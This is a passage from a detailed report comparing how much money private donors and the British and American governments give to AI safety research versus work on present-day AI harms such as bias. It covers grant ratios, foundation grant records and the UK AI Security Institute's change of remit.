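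|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Coefficient Giving | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 | Commitments; 2026 is its own forecast |
| AI safety | Longview Philanthropy | about 30 or less | over 60 | about 350 | Money directed for donors; 2026 extrapolated from June |
| AI safety | OpenAI Foundation | no figure | 0 | about 250 | Extrapolated from mid-year; includes other subjects |
| AI safety | Macroscopic Ventures | no figure | about 30 | 100 | 2026 is a plan |
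| AI safety | Survival and Flourishing Fund | no figure | about 35 | 20 to 40 | 2026 is a plan |
| AI safety | Schmidt Sciences | no figure | 10 | about 20 | Academic safety research only |
| AI safety | These six together | no figure | about 486 | about 1,750 | Sum of the rows above |
| Present-day harms | Ten-foundation pledge, November 2023 | not split by year | not split by year | not split by year | Over 200 in all, partly existing grants |
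| Present-day harms | Humanity AI | not yet launched | launched in October | about 100 | One fifth of the 500 pledged; includes arts and education |
| Present-day harms | European AI & Society Fund | no figure | no figure | no figure | Pledge of €10 million |

Humanity AI's $18 million and MacArthur's $10 million belong inside the $500 million, so adding them would count them twice.

### Working out the ratio

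The ten-to-one ratio comes from dividing Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 by Humanity AI's $100 million. The $1 billion is everything Coefficient promises in one year, including money to be spent in later years, while the $100 million is a fifth of what the foundations behind Humanity AI promised over five years. For example, Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, will receive more than $70 million from Coefficient over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, will receive $68 million over three. These two grants add about $138 million to Coefficient's 2026 commitments, but only about $58 million to its annual spending while both are running.

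Coefficient doesn't publish the average length of its grants. If each one lasted two years, with half paid in the year it was promised and half in the next, its payments in 2026 would be half of $1 billion plus half of $351 million, or about $675 million, and the ratio would fall to just under seven to one. This correction matters most when a donor's giving is growing quickly, because payments lag behind promises. If Coefficient's giving stopped growing, its payments would match its promises within a couple of years.

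Adding the other five safety donors raises the ratio to 17.5 to one, and leaving the arts and education out of Humanity AI's total raises it further. In the May awards, Kinfolk Tech received $500,000 to help people remember through art and technology, Student Defense received $500,000 to help colleges adopt AI, and the Council on Foreign Relations received $500,000 for policy analysis. A count of only the work on present-day harms might exclude those three grants and the $3 million for AI Civics, which will begin with community meetings in libraries, leaving $3.5 million out of $8 million, or 44 per cent. If the rest of the pledge followed the same pattern, Humanity AI would provide about $44 million a year for AI ethics, and the six safety donors would outspend it by forty to one. Eleven awards are a small sample, though, and the AI Civics meetings could well turn to present-day harms such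 as surveillance or job loss.

The opposite case would assume that the foundations give the $200 million of 2023 every year, in addition to Humanity AI. It would also assume that Coefficient's grants last two years, and would leave out Longview and the OpenAI Foundation because their 2026 figures are extrapolations. AI safety would still get nearly three times as much, with $825 million against $300 million for the other side. These assumptions almost certainly overstate the foundations' giving, since six foundations belong to both coalitions and none called the $200 million annual.

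| Assumptions for 2026 | AI safety ($ million) | Present-day harms ($ million) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's commitments against a fifth of Humanity AI's pledge | 1,000 | 100 | 10 to 1 |
| The same, with Coefficient's grants spread over two years | 675 | 100 | 6.8 to 1 |
| All six safety donors, commitments as stated | 1,750 | 100 | 17.5 to 1 |
| All six, with 44 per cent of Humanity AI's money | 1,750 | 44 | 40 to 1 |
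| Four safety donors, Coefficient's grants spread out, plus $200 million a year of older foundation money | 825 | 300 | 2.8 to 1 |

Safety donors also give money to one another, so adding more of them to the total would count some dollars twice. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives small grants to individuals and new projects, got about 40 per cent of its money in 2022 from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient. Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to give $20 million in 2026, takes money from Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund. The smaller funds that reported giving in 2025 would add less than $20 million to that year's total, so double counting among them hardly affects the ratio.

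Grantees' announcements create the same double-counting problem on a larger scale. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) attributes the research organisation's funding to Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two other funders. Adding that $30 million to the funders' totals would count most or all of it twice.

For work on the harms AI does today, the bigger problem is that much of the money isn't labelled as AI funding. The European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe* (2023) found that few foundations used the term "artificial intelligence" in their programmes. Most described their focus as democracy. A grant to a human rights group that challenges a police algorithm may appear in the accounts under human rights. This money must lower the true ratio somewhat, but no one has added it up.

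Some large gifts fit neither side. In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits exploring how AI could help with community services, the arts and local news (*Supporting Communities*, OpenAI Foundation, 2026). In July 2025 the Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and others promised $1 billion over 15 years for AI tools to help public defenders, social workers and parole officers. Counting that as work on present-day harms would add $67 million a year to that side. But the money pays for using AI, and software for parole officers is the kind of product that AI ethics researchers audit.

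### Two totals for Coefficient in 2025

Coefficient says it committed $351 million to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" in 2025, but people who add up the grants on its website get about $400 million. Their count covers 226 grants from two funds, Navigating Transformative AI and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities. Global catastrophic risks include pandemics as well as AI, so the second fund probably adds some grants that Coefficient wouldn't call AI safety. Coefficient's figure may also leave out some of its spending on AI policy, since its description doesn't mention policy.

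The outside count should be too low because the website doesn't list every grant, yet it is $49 million higher than Coefficient's own figure. If Coefficient's figure includes the unlisted grants, the difference in scope must be larger than $49 million. The choice of total makes little difference to the comparison with Humanity AI. The 2025 ratio is either 3.5 or 4 to one against Humanity AI's $100 million a year, though Humanity AI had barely begun that year.

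### Typical grants

Coefficient recently approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. AI Now and DAIR each received $500,000, the standard grant from Humanity AI's pool. Resolution's grant is 320 times that amount and 20 times what all the May recipients received combined. AI Now also received a separate $2 million from MacArthur, but Resolution's grant is still 64 times AI Now's total from the two funders.

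Most safety grants are much smaller. Coefficient's 226 public grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, but a few very large grants can pull up an average. The median AI safety grant in Open Philanthropy's earlier records was about $257,000, roughly half of what Humanity AI gave DAIR. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 89 grants in 2025 averaged about $390,000. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients that shared just over $5 million from an industry-backed fund, or nearly $500,000 each on average. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* paid 18 organisations an average of about $620,000 in its first nine months.

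The two sides' grant competitions are similar. Applications for Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) closed two days after Humanity AI's. Astralis is offering about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, and most of the grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. A small safety group and a small ethics group can expect grants of roughly the same size, but only the safety group has a realistic chance of growing until a donor offers it $70 million. Most of Coefficient's grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

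Part of the difference comes from the cost of the work. Coefficient encourages grantees to ask for more computing power, which some technical research needs in large amounts, and for salaries that can compete for top talent. A policy institute or a community project needs much less money for either. FAR.AI's $30 million will help it grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 and pay for fellowships and events. The difference in funding is therefore larger than the difference in the number of people at work.

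But AI ethics groups have had little financial security. When the European AI & Society Fund surveyed its grantees in early 2023, many expected that without further funding they would have to cut back their AI work sharply or stop it. They most wanted core funding for several years, which pays for staff and rent as well as particular projects. Some said they could offer employees only short contracts. Two-thirds of the grantees relied on at least one of the foundations behind the Fund, so a change of strategy at a single large donor could endanger several groups at once.

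### The gap before 2023

AI safety began with much less money than it has now. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated that the field spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at two organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Spending rose to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, and was forecast to reach $10.5 million in 2017. These totals include a rough guess at what companies spent on their own safety researchers, so donations were lower than the totals.

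AI ethics had richer backers at that point. In January 2017 the Knight Foundation, Omidyar Network, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and others set up a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI, according to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017). The fund was about four times what the safety field had spent in 2016, but its money was spread over several years. Its first round of grants came to $7.6 million, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M*. The initiative at MIT and Harvard received $26 million from 2017 to 2022, or about $4.3 million a year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good*. Since other foundations were also funding AI ethics, the two fields were probably roughly similar in size in 2017.

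Funding for the two sides then grew at different speeds. A manager at the MacArthur Foundation told the European AI & Society Fund's researchers that the big American push into technology and society came around 2017. A smaller one followed in 2020, when protests over police killings drew several foundations to work on biased algorithms. Hardly any new donors appeared after that, and by mid-2023 American funders were losing interest in work against bias.

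AI safety continued to attract new donors. A fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX promised about $32 million to AI safety projects in the first eight months of 2022, before FTX collapsed. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, more than Humanity AI's entire five-year pledge. The Institute didn't spend it all at once, so it is hard to assign to any one year, but if it is counted, there was a large funding gap between the two sides well before ChatGPT.

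Without that gift, the figures for 2023 are close. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety that year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4 million, for a total of roughly $80 million. The ten foundations' $200 million comes to $80 million a year if they meant it to last two and a half years, or $40 million a year if they meant it to last five. The critics of 2023 were right that AI safety had very rich backers, but these records don't show that AI ethics was receiving much less.

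The ratio of safety funding to funding for present-day harms has since grown sharply because safety donors increased their giving. Coefficient's commitments doubled in 2025 and will probably almost triple in 2026. Humanity AI's average of $100 million a year may be little more than the foundations were already giving in 2023, but these totals show no sign that the foundations cut their spending as the safety donors expanded.

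## Would the safety donors' money otherwise have gone to present-day harms?

Probably very little of the money would have gone to present-day harms. The biggest safety donors were choosing between AI risk and causes such as global health, farm animals and biosecurity, and the foundations that support AI ethics gave its best-known organisations more after 2023 than before. But safety funding is now so much larger that diverting even a small share of it from AI ethics would matter. If 5 per cent of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026 would otherwise have gone to AI ethics, the loss is $50 million for the year, or half of Humanity AI's average annual funding.

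### Old endowments and new fortunes

Most safety money comes from living people who made their fortunes in technology. Moskovitz and Tuna's money comes from Facebook, Tallinn helped build Skype, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. Much of the money for work on present-day harms comes from older institutions. The Ford Foundation is 90 years old and has an endowment of $16 billion. MacArthur dates from 1970 and had assets of about $8.7 billion in 2023, according to InfluenceWatch's *John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation*. Mellon and Packard are also decades old.

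A foundation that intends to last indefinitely spends only a small part of its assets each year. MacArthur's expenses in 2023 were $415 million, just under 5 per cent of its assets. Moskovitz and Tuna can raise their giving as fast as their staff find good projects, and Coefficient's AI safety commitments will have grown about sixfold from 2024 to 2026. This difference in how fast donors can increase their giving would have opened a funding gap between the two fields even if no donor had considered both.

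This split between old and new money has exceptions. Omidyar Network, a member of Humanity AI, spends a fortune made at eBay. Data & Society's list of funders begins in 2013 with only Microsoft and its research arm. The list runs to 2024 and never names Open Philanthropy, though a few donors are anonymous. Data & Society therefore can't have lost existing grants from Open Philanthropy, only grants it might have received if Open Philanthropy had seen AI differently.

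### What else Open Philanthropy might have funded

Karnofsky's 2016 case for working on AI risk is the best evidence of where else the money might have gone. He called the problem highly neglected because little of the fast-growing research on AI addressed it, and because government funders seemed to "operate under heavy constraints". A donor who looks for neglected problems will tend to pass over AI ethics, since Ford and MacArthur already fund it.

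He explicitly compared work on AI with Open Philanthropy's work on American policy. Even after discounting for the possibility that transformative AI was more than twenty years away, he thought the stakes were higher than in any policy issue the organisation had taken on. He mentioned nearer developments, including new kinds of surveillance and changes in policing, and saw helping with them as a possible side benefit, but he wrote that most of the cause's importance came from transformative AI. Without that prospect, AI would have been one policy issue among many at Open Philanthropy, and it is hard to see why it would have ranked near the top.

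Global health would have been a strong competitor for the money. By March 2019 it had received more than $327 million, more than any other cause Open Philanthropy supported, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*. Biosecurity is another candidate. Coefficient Giving's grants for it rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million by about September 2026. The organisation is also giving significantly more to global health and farm animal welfare this year, so its AI safety funding has not obviously grown at the expense of any of these causes. Its staff say their own time is the main limit on what they can do, so a dollar not given to AI safety might have stayed invested for a few more years.

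There is a little evidence that some work on current problems may have gained money, rather than lost it, because a donor feared a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy published a list of 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that it had made at least partly to influence how governments and companies handle AI. One, in 2016, went to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Open Philanthropy also paid for more immediate policy work. None of the 37 went to AI Now, Data & Society or the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group founded by Joy Buolamwini.

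The neglectedness rule is now harder for safety donors to invoke, because AI ethics has far less money than AI safety. Coefficient could reply that neglect depends on how much a problem needs rather than on how much a related problem gets, and that it still sees more promising projects than people to work on them. That defence is reasonable, but it makes the rule depend heavily on how large the donor thinks the danger is. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely would say AI safety already gets enough.

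### Jaan Tallinn's experiment with fairness

Tallinn has gone further than Moskovitz and Tuna in setting aside money for the other side's concerns. Since 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises him on grants, has run a separate Fairness Track. The fund defines a fair society as one where "morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's life chances". It says fairness is good in itself and also a step towards reducing future risks from AI.

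The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names the three fairness judges as Irene Solaiman, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár. Kasirzadeh and Gyevnár later wrote the study of how rarely the two fields engage with each other. The fund expected the three judges to recommend $2 million to $4 million, but they recommended only $1.8 million. Judges on a parallel freedom track, with the same planned budget, recommended $14 million.

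The fairness judges gave their largest award, $318,000, to the Centre for the Governance of AI. They gave $170,000 each to FAR.AI and Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University. The Centre and FAR.AI, which safety donors already supported, together received more than a quarter of the fairness money. This may reflect who applied as much as what the judges wanted.

AI accounted for 86 per cent of Tallinn's 2025 round and biosecurity for 7 per cent, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). SecureDNA, a biosecurity project, was due to get $1.5 million, nearly as much as the fairness judges gave to all their grantees combined. If Tallinn lost interest in AI safety, his money would be more likely to go to preventing pandemics than to fixing biased algorithms.

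### Four organisations, before and after 2023

The foundations that fund AI ethics might have lost interest in it even if safety donors had never considered it. Their grant records can partly test this. Ford's *Grants Database* goes back to 2006. MacArthur lists each grant under the charity that legally receives it, which is often a host organisation when the group is young. For example, Gebru's DAIR first appears on MacArthur's page for *Code for Science and Society*, and AI Now appears on its pages for *New York University* and *Aspiration*.

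The table gives grants of at least $50,000, in thousands of dollars, by the year of approval.

| Organisation | Ford, to 2022 | Ford, 2023 onwards | MacArthur, to 2022 | MacArthur, 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | 121 (2020), 570 (2021) | 1,330 (2023), 710 (2025) | none listed | 250 (2023) |
| DAIR | 1,000 (2021) | 1,100 (2023), 1,250 (2025) | 1,000 (2021) | 450 (2023), 800 (2025) |
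| AI Now | 250 (2017), 250 (2019), 170 (2022) | 300 (2023), 275 (2024), 1,383 (2025) | 1,500 (2017) | 300 (2025), 2,000 (2026) |
| Data & Society | several grants, amounts not included | 775 (2023) | 1,275 (2014), 400 (2016), 600 (2018), 900 (2020) | 1,400 (2024), 500 (2026) |

Excluding Ford's grants to Data & Society, the two foundations approved about $3.8 million for these four organisations from 2020 to 2022 and $9.5 million from 2023 to 2025. These totals overstate the rise, because DAIR only began in 2021 and AI Now was still partly funded by its 2017 grant. Dividing each grant by its duration gives a fairer comparison.

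Buolamwini's group did especially well in 2023, the year she complained in her book that resources were shifting away from existing harms. Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Algorithmic Justice League* records $1.33 million over three years. MacArthur added $250,000 and the Heising-Simons Foundation $400,000. Together, these grants were nearly three times what Ford had given the group in 2020 and 2021. The group's position has since weakened, because the two older Ford grants, worth about $557,000 a year together, ended in the first half of 2026, and Ford's October 2025 grant is worth about $355,000 a year.

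DAIR's funding has been steadier. The Ford Foundation's first grant was worth $400,000 a year, its 2023 grant $550,000 and its 2025 grant about $714,000. MacArthur's funding fell from $500,000 a year in 2021 to about $436,000 in its 2025 grant. Their combined annual funding still rose by more than a quarter, though inflation will have offset much of the increase.

AI Now's funding did slump. In early 2021 it was receiving almost $480,000 a year from a 2017 MacArthur grant and a 2019 Ford Foundation grant. Both had run out by spring 2022, and Ford's next grant was only $170,000 for twelve months. In 2023 and 2024 Ford paid about $265,000 a year. By late 2025 AI Now had $300,000 from MacArthur and two one-year Ford grants of $1,015,000 and $367,500.

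A critic looking only at 2021 to 2024 could reasonably call that a loss, but it began before ChatGPT came out and before the argument about extinction reached the newspapers. AI Now's host also changed from New York University to Aspiration around then, which may have disrupted its fundraising.

MacArthur's general support for Data & Society rose from $300,000 a year in its 2018 and 2020 grants to about $467,000 in 2024, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Data & Society Research Institute*. In 2023 the institute also won $775,000 from the Ford Foundation, $1 million from the Mellon Foundation, $750,000 from the Packard Foundation and $600,000 from the Hewlett Foundation. The institute lists nine funders with new grants in 2023 and 16 in 2024.

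These records are incomplete. Ford's database has a $0 entry for AI Now in February 2025 and another for Data & Society in November 2024. The AI Now entry may be a grant that Ford reissued when the institute became a separate company, but the database doesn't list a reason. A bigger weakness is that all four organisations are famous and still exist, so a group that closed in 2024, or one that nobody managed to start, would not show up. The foundations might also have given even more if extinction risk had stayed out of the news.

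Ford's overall budget makes that last possibility less likely. Ford gave $609 million in 2023, of which these four organisations got about $3.5 million, or 0.6 per cent. If it had wanted to double their grants, it could have found the money in any of its programmes. Their main competition for Ford's money was other work on equality and justice, not AI safety.

Ford's internal decisions matter a great deal to these groups. AI Now's $1,015,000 came from BUILD, a programme of long-term, flexible support. Devex's *The Ford Foundation's BUILD initiative is over, but its influence isn't* reports that BUILD has ended and that Ford's new president told staff she supports carrying BUILD's approach forward. AI Now's two Ford grants expired in August and October 2026, and DAIR's latest one in September. If their funding falls next year, the end of BUILD will be a more obvious explanation than Open Philanthropy.

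### Has anyone switched?

There is no clear public case of a foundation abandoning AI ethics for existential risk, or the reverse. Tallinn's Fairness Track is a small move towards AI ethics. Ford made an even smaller move towards long-term risk in November 2023, when it gave $200,000 in core support to the AI Policy and Governance Working Group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The grant covers both "near- and long-term harms".

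Some older foundations have also funded work to prevent catastrophes. In 1991 Carnegie and MacArthur paid for a task force on the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons, and its report helped persuade the US Senate to fund the weapons' dismantling. Open Philanthropy cites this effort as a model for its own work on AI. MacArthur could presumably have treated AI as the next such danger, but most of its AI grants have gone to research on rights, work and democracy.

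AI Now comes closest to being a grantee that changed its subject. In 2017 MacArthur funded it to study bias, labour, basic rights, and "critical infrastructure and safety". The 2025 grant was for work on AI, national security and geopolitics, and MacArthur's $2 million grant in 2026 was also for national security. This is weak evidence that AI Now started talking about danger to attract money, because neither of the later grants came from a safety donor, national security covers much besides extinction, and AI Now's share of the Humanity AI pool pays for work on labour, climate and government.

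Most of the grantees known to have lost money because a safety donor changed its mind worked on AI safety or were close to that field. By early 2025 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on whether digital minds could be conscious, and groups from the rationalist community, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

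### Influence without a transfer

Critics have a better argument than the one about direct transfers, which is that a very large donor can change what other funders think is worth funding. Its grantees write the reports that other foundations read, run the training courses that produce future programme officers, and advise rich people newly interested in AI. A foundation might then never fund an audit of hiring software because nobody it consults considers that the important problem. No grant moves from one organisation to another, so a grant database would not show the loss.

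Large donors can also raise costs. If AI ethics groups have to match the salaries at Coefficient's grantees to keep a programmer or a policy expert, the same grant will pay for less work. DAIR could end up employing fewer people despite its modest increase.

So far, though, there is little sign that the older foundations are copying the safety donors. The Star's *Foundations seek to advance AI for good* reported in 2023 that both long-established foundations and technology billionaires were increasing their AI grants, and that much of the money was for "ethical AI" or technology for good. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which funds public-interest uses of AI as well as policy work, has increased its giving slowly. It announced $66.4 million in grants in 2023 (*Foundation awards $66.4 million to advance AI and data solutions*), followed by $73.5 million in 2024 and $75.8 million in 2025.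 Humanity AI was a much bigger step, and its members chose to focus on democracy, work and education rather than the risk of extinction.

The best evidence for the critics is that American funders were losing interest in work against bias by mid-2023, which fits the timing of their claim. But lawsuits against diversity programmes were also making such work riskier in the United States. The risk was great enough that in 2024 MacArthur gave $250,000 to a New York University centre that tracks these lawsuits. Either the lawsuits or the attention to existential risk could have put funders off, and public grant records can't separate the two.

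The argument works best for donors who haven't chosen a cause. The Ford Foundation has decades of commitments to civil rights groups and a staff that knows them. An engineer who has suddenly become rich has neither, and is much more likely to accept the first persuasive account of which AI problems matter.

### Gifts from AI company staff

Many such engineers work at Anthropic. The company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. At its February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, those pledges were worth about $37.8 billion, roughly 75 times Humanity AI's five-year pledge. Other employees have also promised shares, and Anthropic has said it will match their gifts. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and their value depends on the price at which the shares are eventually sold. FTX's donations vanished when the company collapsed, which is a reason not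 to spend such money before it arrives.

Safety organisations are best placed to receive the prospective donors' money. Many of these donors already worry about catastrophic risk, some have ties to effective altruism, and the advisers they would naturally turn to, such as Coefficient and Longview, specialise in such risks. One grantmaker estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants, so a few people's opinions could influence where billions of dollars go.

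Even some safety campaigners expect to lose out, because they fear that donors whose wealth comes from Anthropic will pay for technical research that suits the company and avoid groups that want governments to halt AI development. Safety donors outside the company have also warned that the field depends too much on one funder's judgement, and would like the new donors to fund different work. Some of that work could address present-day harms, and even one per cent of the founders' pledges would be $378 million at the February valuation.

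AI wealth can reach community groups. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) reports that the fund's first round gave $40.5 million to 208 American organisations in December 2025, with no restrictions on how they spent it. But the fund exists to spread the benefits of AI, and an AI company's foundation can more easily support a food bank that wants to use a chatbot than a critic of the industry. The Ford Foundation funds AI Now's research on "unaccountable and concentrated power within the tech industry". To get money from the new AI fortunes, AI Now would have to ask people whose shares are worth more if that power grows.

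## How do governments divide their research money?

Researchers who can't get foundation money can apply to governments, which have much more to give. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's largest public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. Much of that will help people build or use AI, for example to find faults on the railways. Governments spend far less on research into what can go wrong with AI. Most of Britain's spending on this has gone to an institute that tests the most advanced models, and in 2025 ministers removed bias from its remit. That year the United States government cancelled dozens of grants for research on misinformation, along with others on deepfakes and AI bias. Both governments' decisions hurt researchers who study present-day harms, but politics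 and national security explain those decisions much better than fear of extinction does.

### Britain's institute and its budget

In April 2023 the British government promised £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of the Bletchley summit. The institute employs scientists to test powerful models, often before companies release them, and gives grants to outside researchers.

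The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran the institute until 2026. In its research plans, DSIT (2025) allocated the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. The drop to £60 million was a 9 per cent cut before inflation, though the department thought the lower amount would be enough to "maintain current operations".

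Those plans changed a year later, in October 2026, when the Chancellor, John Healey, promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury didn't say what period the money covers. If it covers the four years to March 2030, the institute's average budget will rise from £60 million to £90 million a year. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* attributed the increase to growing worry about cyberattacks after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing.

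The £120 million was part of a package for AI safety and British technology firms that *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) valued at more than £700 million. Healey also promised £165 million for defence against biological threats and £130 million for two cyber-defence projects, bringing the security items to £415 million. Research on how AI will change jobs will get £10 million a year.

Not all of the £415 million is spending on existential risk. A project that stops hackers from shutting down a hospital, for example, addresses a harm that already happens. The institute's grants are similarly mixed. Its £15 million Alignment Project, whose partners include Anthropic, Amazon and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, funds research on keeping AI systems from behaving harmfully, according to Greenberg's *UK AI Security Institute Launches New £15M Project*. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched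 for AI security research* describes a £5 million fund that offers up to £200,000 per project for work on preventing misuse and keeping critical systems running. An older £8.5 million programme supports research on "systemic safety", meaning society's ability to cope with AI once it is in wide use. Applicants could propose work on deepfakes and misinformation.

### British money for fairness

The British programmes with "fairness" or "responsible" in their names are smaller. In October 2023 the government offered up to £400,000 through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for ways to find and correct bias in AI systems. Earlier that year UKRI gave £31 million to Responsible AI UK, a network of universities led from Southampton. The network studies trustworthy AI in general, so only part of its work concerns bias or other present-day harms.

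| Programme | Money | Period | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £66 million | 2025–26 | Testing advanced models, research on serious risks |
| AI Security Institute | £240 million, plus £120 million promised in 2026 | 2026–27 to 2029–30 (no period given for the £120 million) | The same |
| Alignment Project | £15 million | Not stated | Preventing harmful behaviour by AI systems |
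| Systemic safety grants | £8.5 million | From 2024 | Society's ability to cope with AI, including deepfakes |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | From 2025 | Misuse and failures of critical systems |
| Responsible AI UK | £31 million | From 2023 | Trustworthy AI in general |
| Fairness Innovation Challenge | Up to £0.4 million | From 2023 | Bias and discrimination |

The institute runs the three grant programmes listed below it, so adding them to its budget could count some money twice.

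If Responsible AI UK spreads its £31 million over about five years, it spends a little over £6 million a year. Adding the whole of the Fairness Innovation Challenge brings the annual total to about £6.6 million, compared with the institute's £66 million in 2025–26. This ten-to-one ratio matches the headline ratio for private donors. The true ratio is probably lower, because the institute spends some of its budget on fraud and other current crimes. The calculation also leaves out ordinary university grants on bias and the money regulators spend from their general budgets on acting against discriminatory software.

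### "It will not focus on bias"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's Technology Secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on subjects including AI-generated images of child abuse.

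Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said that its "focus from the start has been on security". These claims are hard to reconcile with the government's statements in 2023. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the institute, wanted it to examine every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, added that the institute had looked at how AI might manipulate public opinion, or reinforce bias when transport and emergency services use it. It had also invited grant applications on these subjects. Hogarth may well have been right that most of the staff worked on security, but the institute's official work had included bias.

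Ten days after the speech, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, to explain who would deal with bias instead. He said his own department was doing so through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. His written statement to Parliament that day, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), was milder than the press release. In it, he wrote that the team's work "doesn't centre on" free speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". He gave no sums in either document. The only programme he named for bias, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, was a £400,000 competition that the previous government had opened sixteen months earlier.

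Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research group that studies AI's effects on society, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the institute's scope. He mentioned scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan for such harms. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

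In AI Now's statement, the organisation's chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), concentrated on the institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and didn't mention bias. She argued that using advanced models in defence could endanger national security, because they can leak sensitive training data and are open to cyberattack. She welcomed signs that the institute might investigate this, but feared that it would examine military systems superficially and then approve them. She wanted the evaluators to be independent of the companies.

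None of these critics blamed people who worry about extinction. Meyer thought those people had lost too, because the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on the possibility of AI "running amok". He was probably wrong about that. In his letter, Kyle cited Yoshua Bengio's 2025 safety report on the risks that the models themselves might pose, and said the country must not ignore them. The Alignment Project followed within months.

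The institute therefore dropped its work on bias, kept its work on loss of control, and took on more work against fraud and child abuse images, which are also present-day harms. This separated crime and security from discrimination, so it didn't match the division between present and future harms that the hijacking charge depends on.

Kyle's assurance about bias has become harder to check. In July 2026 the UK government broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to its *Machinery of Government changes*. The culture department would take charge of misinformation, and the Office for Equality and Opportunity would move to the housing ministry. The government's fact sheet listed no new department for the Fairness Innovation Challenge or AI assurance.

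### Two American programmes worth $20 million each

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of the basic research at American universities. In 2019 it set up a programme called Fairness in Artificial Intelligence with Amazon, and each promised up to $10 million over three years. In its call for proposals, NSF (2021) offered between $600,000 and $1 million per project. The programme has since closed. According to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, the award budgets listed on the agency's website exclude Amazon's share, so adding them up gives too low a total.

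In 2023 NSF started another $20 million programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with money from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It funded research on keeping machine-learning systems safe, including in conditions their designers hadn't foreseen. This research could apply to both delivery robots and a future superintelligence.

NSF and Amazon had promised only three years of funding from the start, and there is no sign that Open Philanthropy had anything to do with the end of their partnership. NSF also kept funding studies of bias and misinformation through its ordinary grants. A critic could still see displacement, because a fairness programme ended and a safety programme of the same size began with a safety donor's money.

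The critic would have a better case if they objected to how such partnerships work. A donor who offers to share the cost can get a public agency to spend its own money on the donor's subject, even if the agency chooses the winning projects. Amazon, which sells AI systems, had as good an opportunity as safety donors to draw public money towards its subject, fairness.

### The grants NSF cancelled

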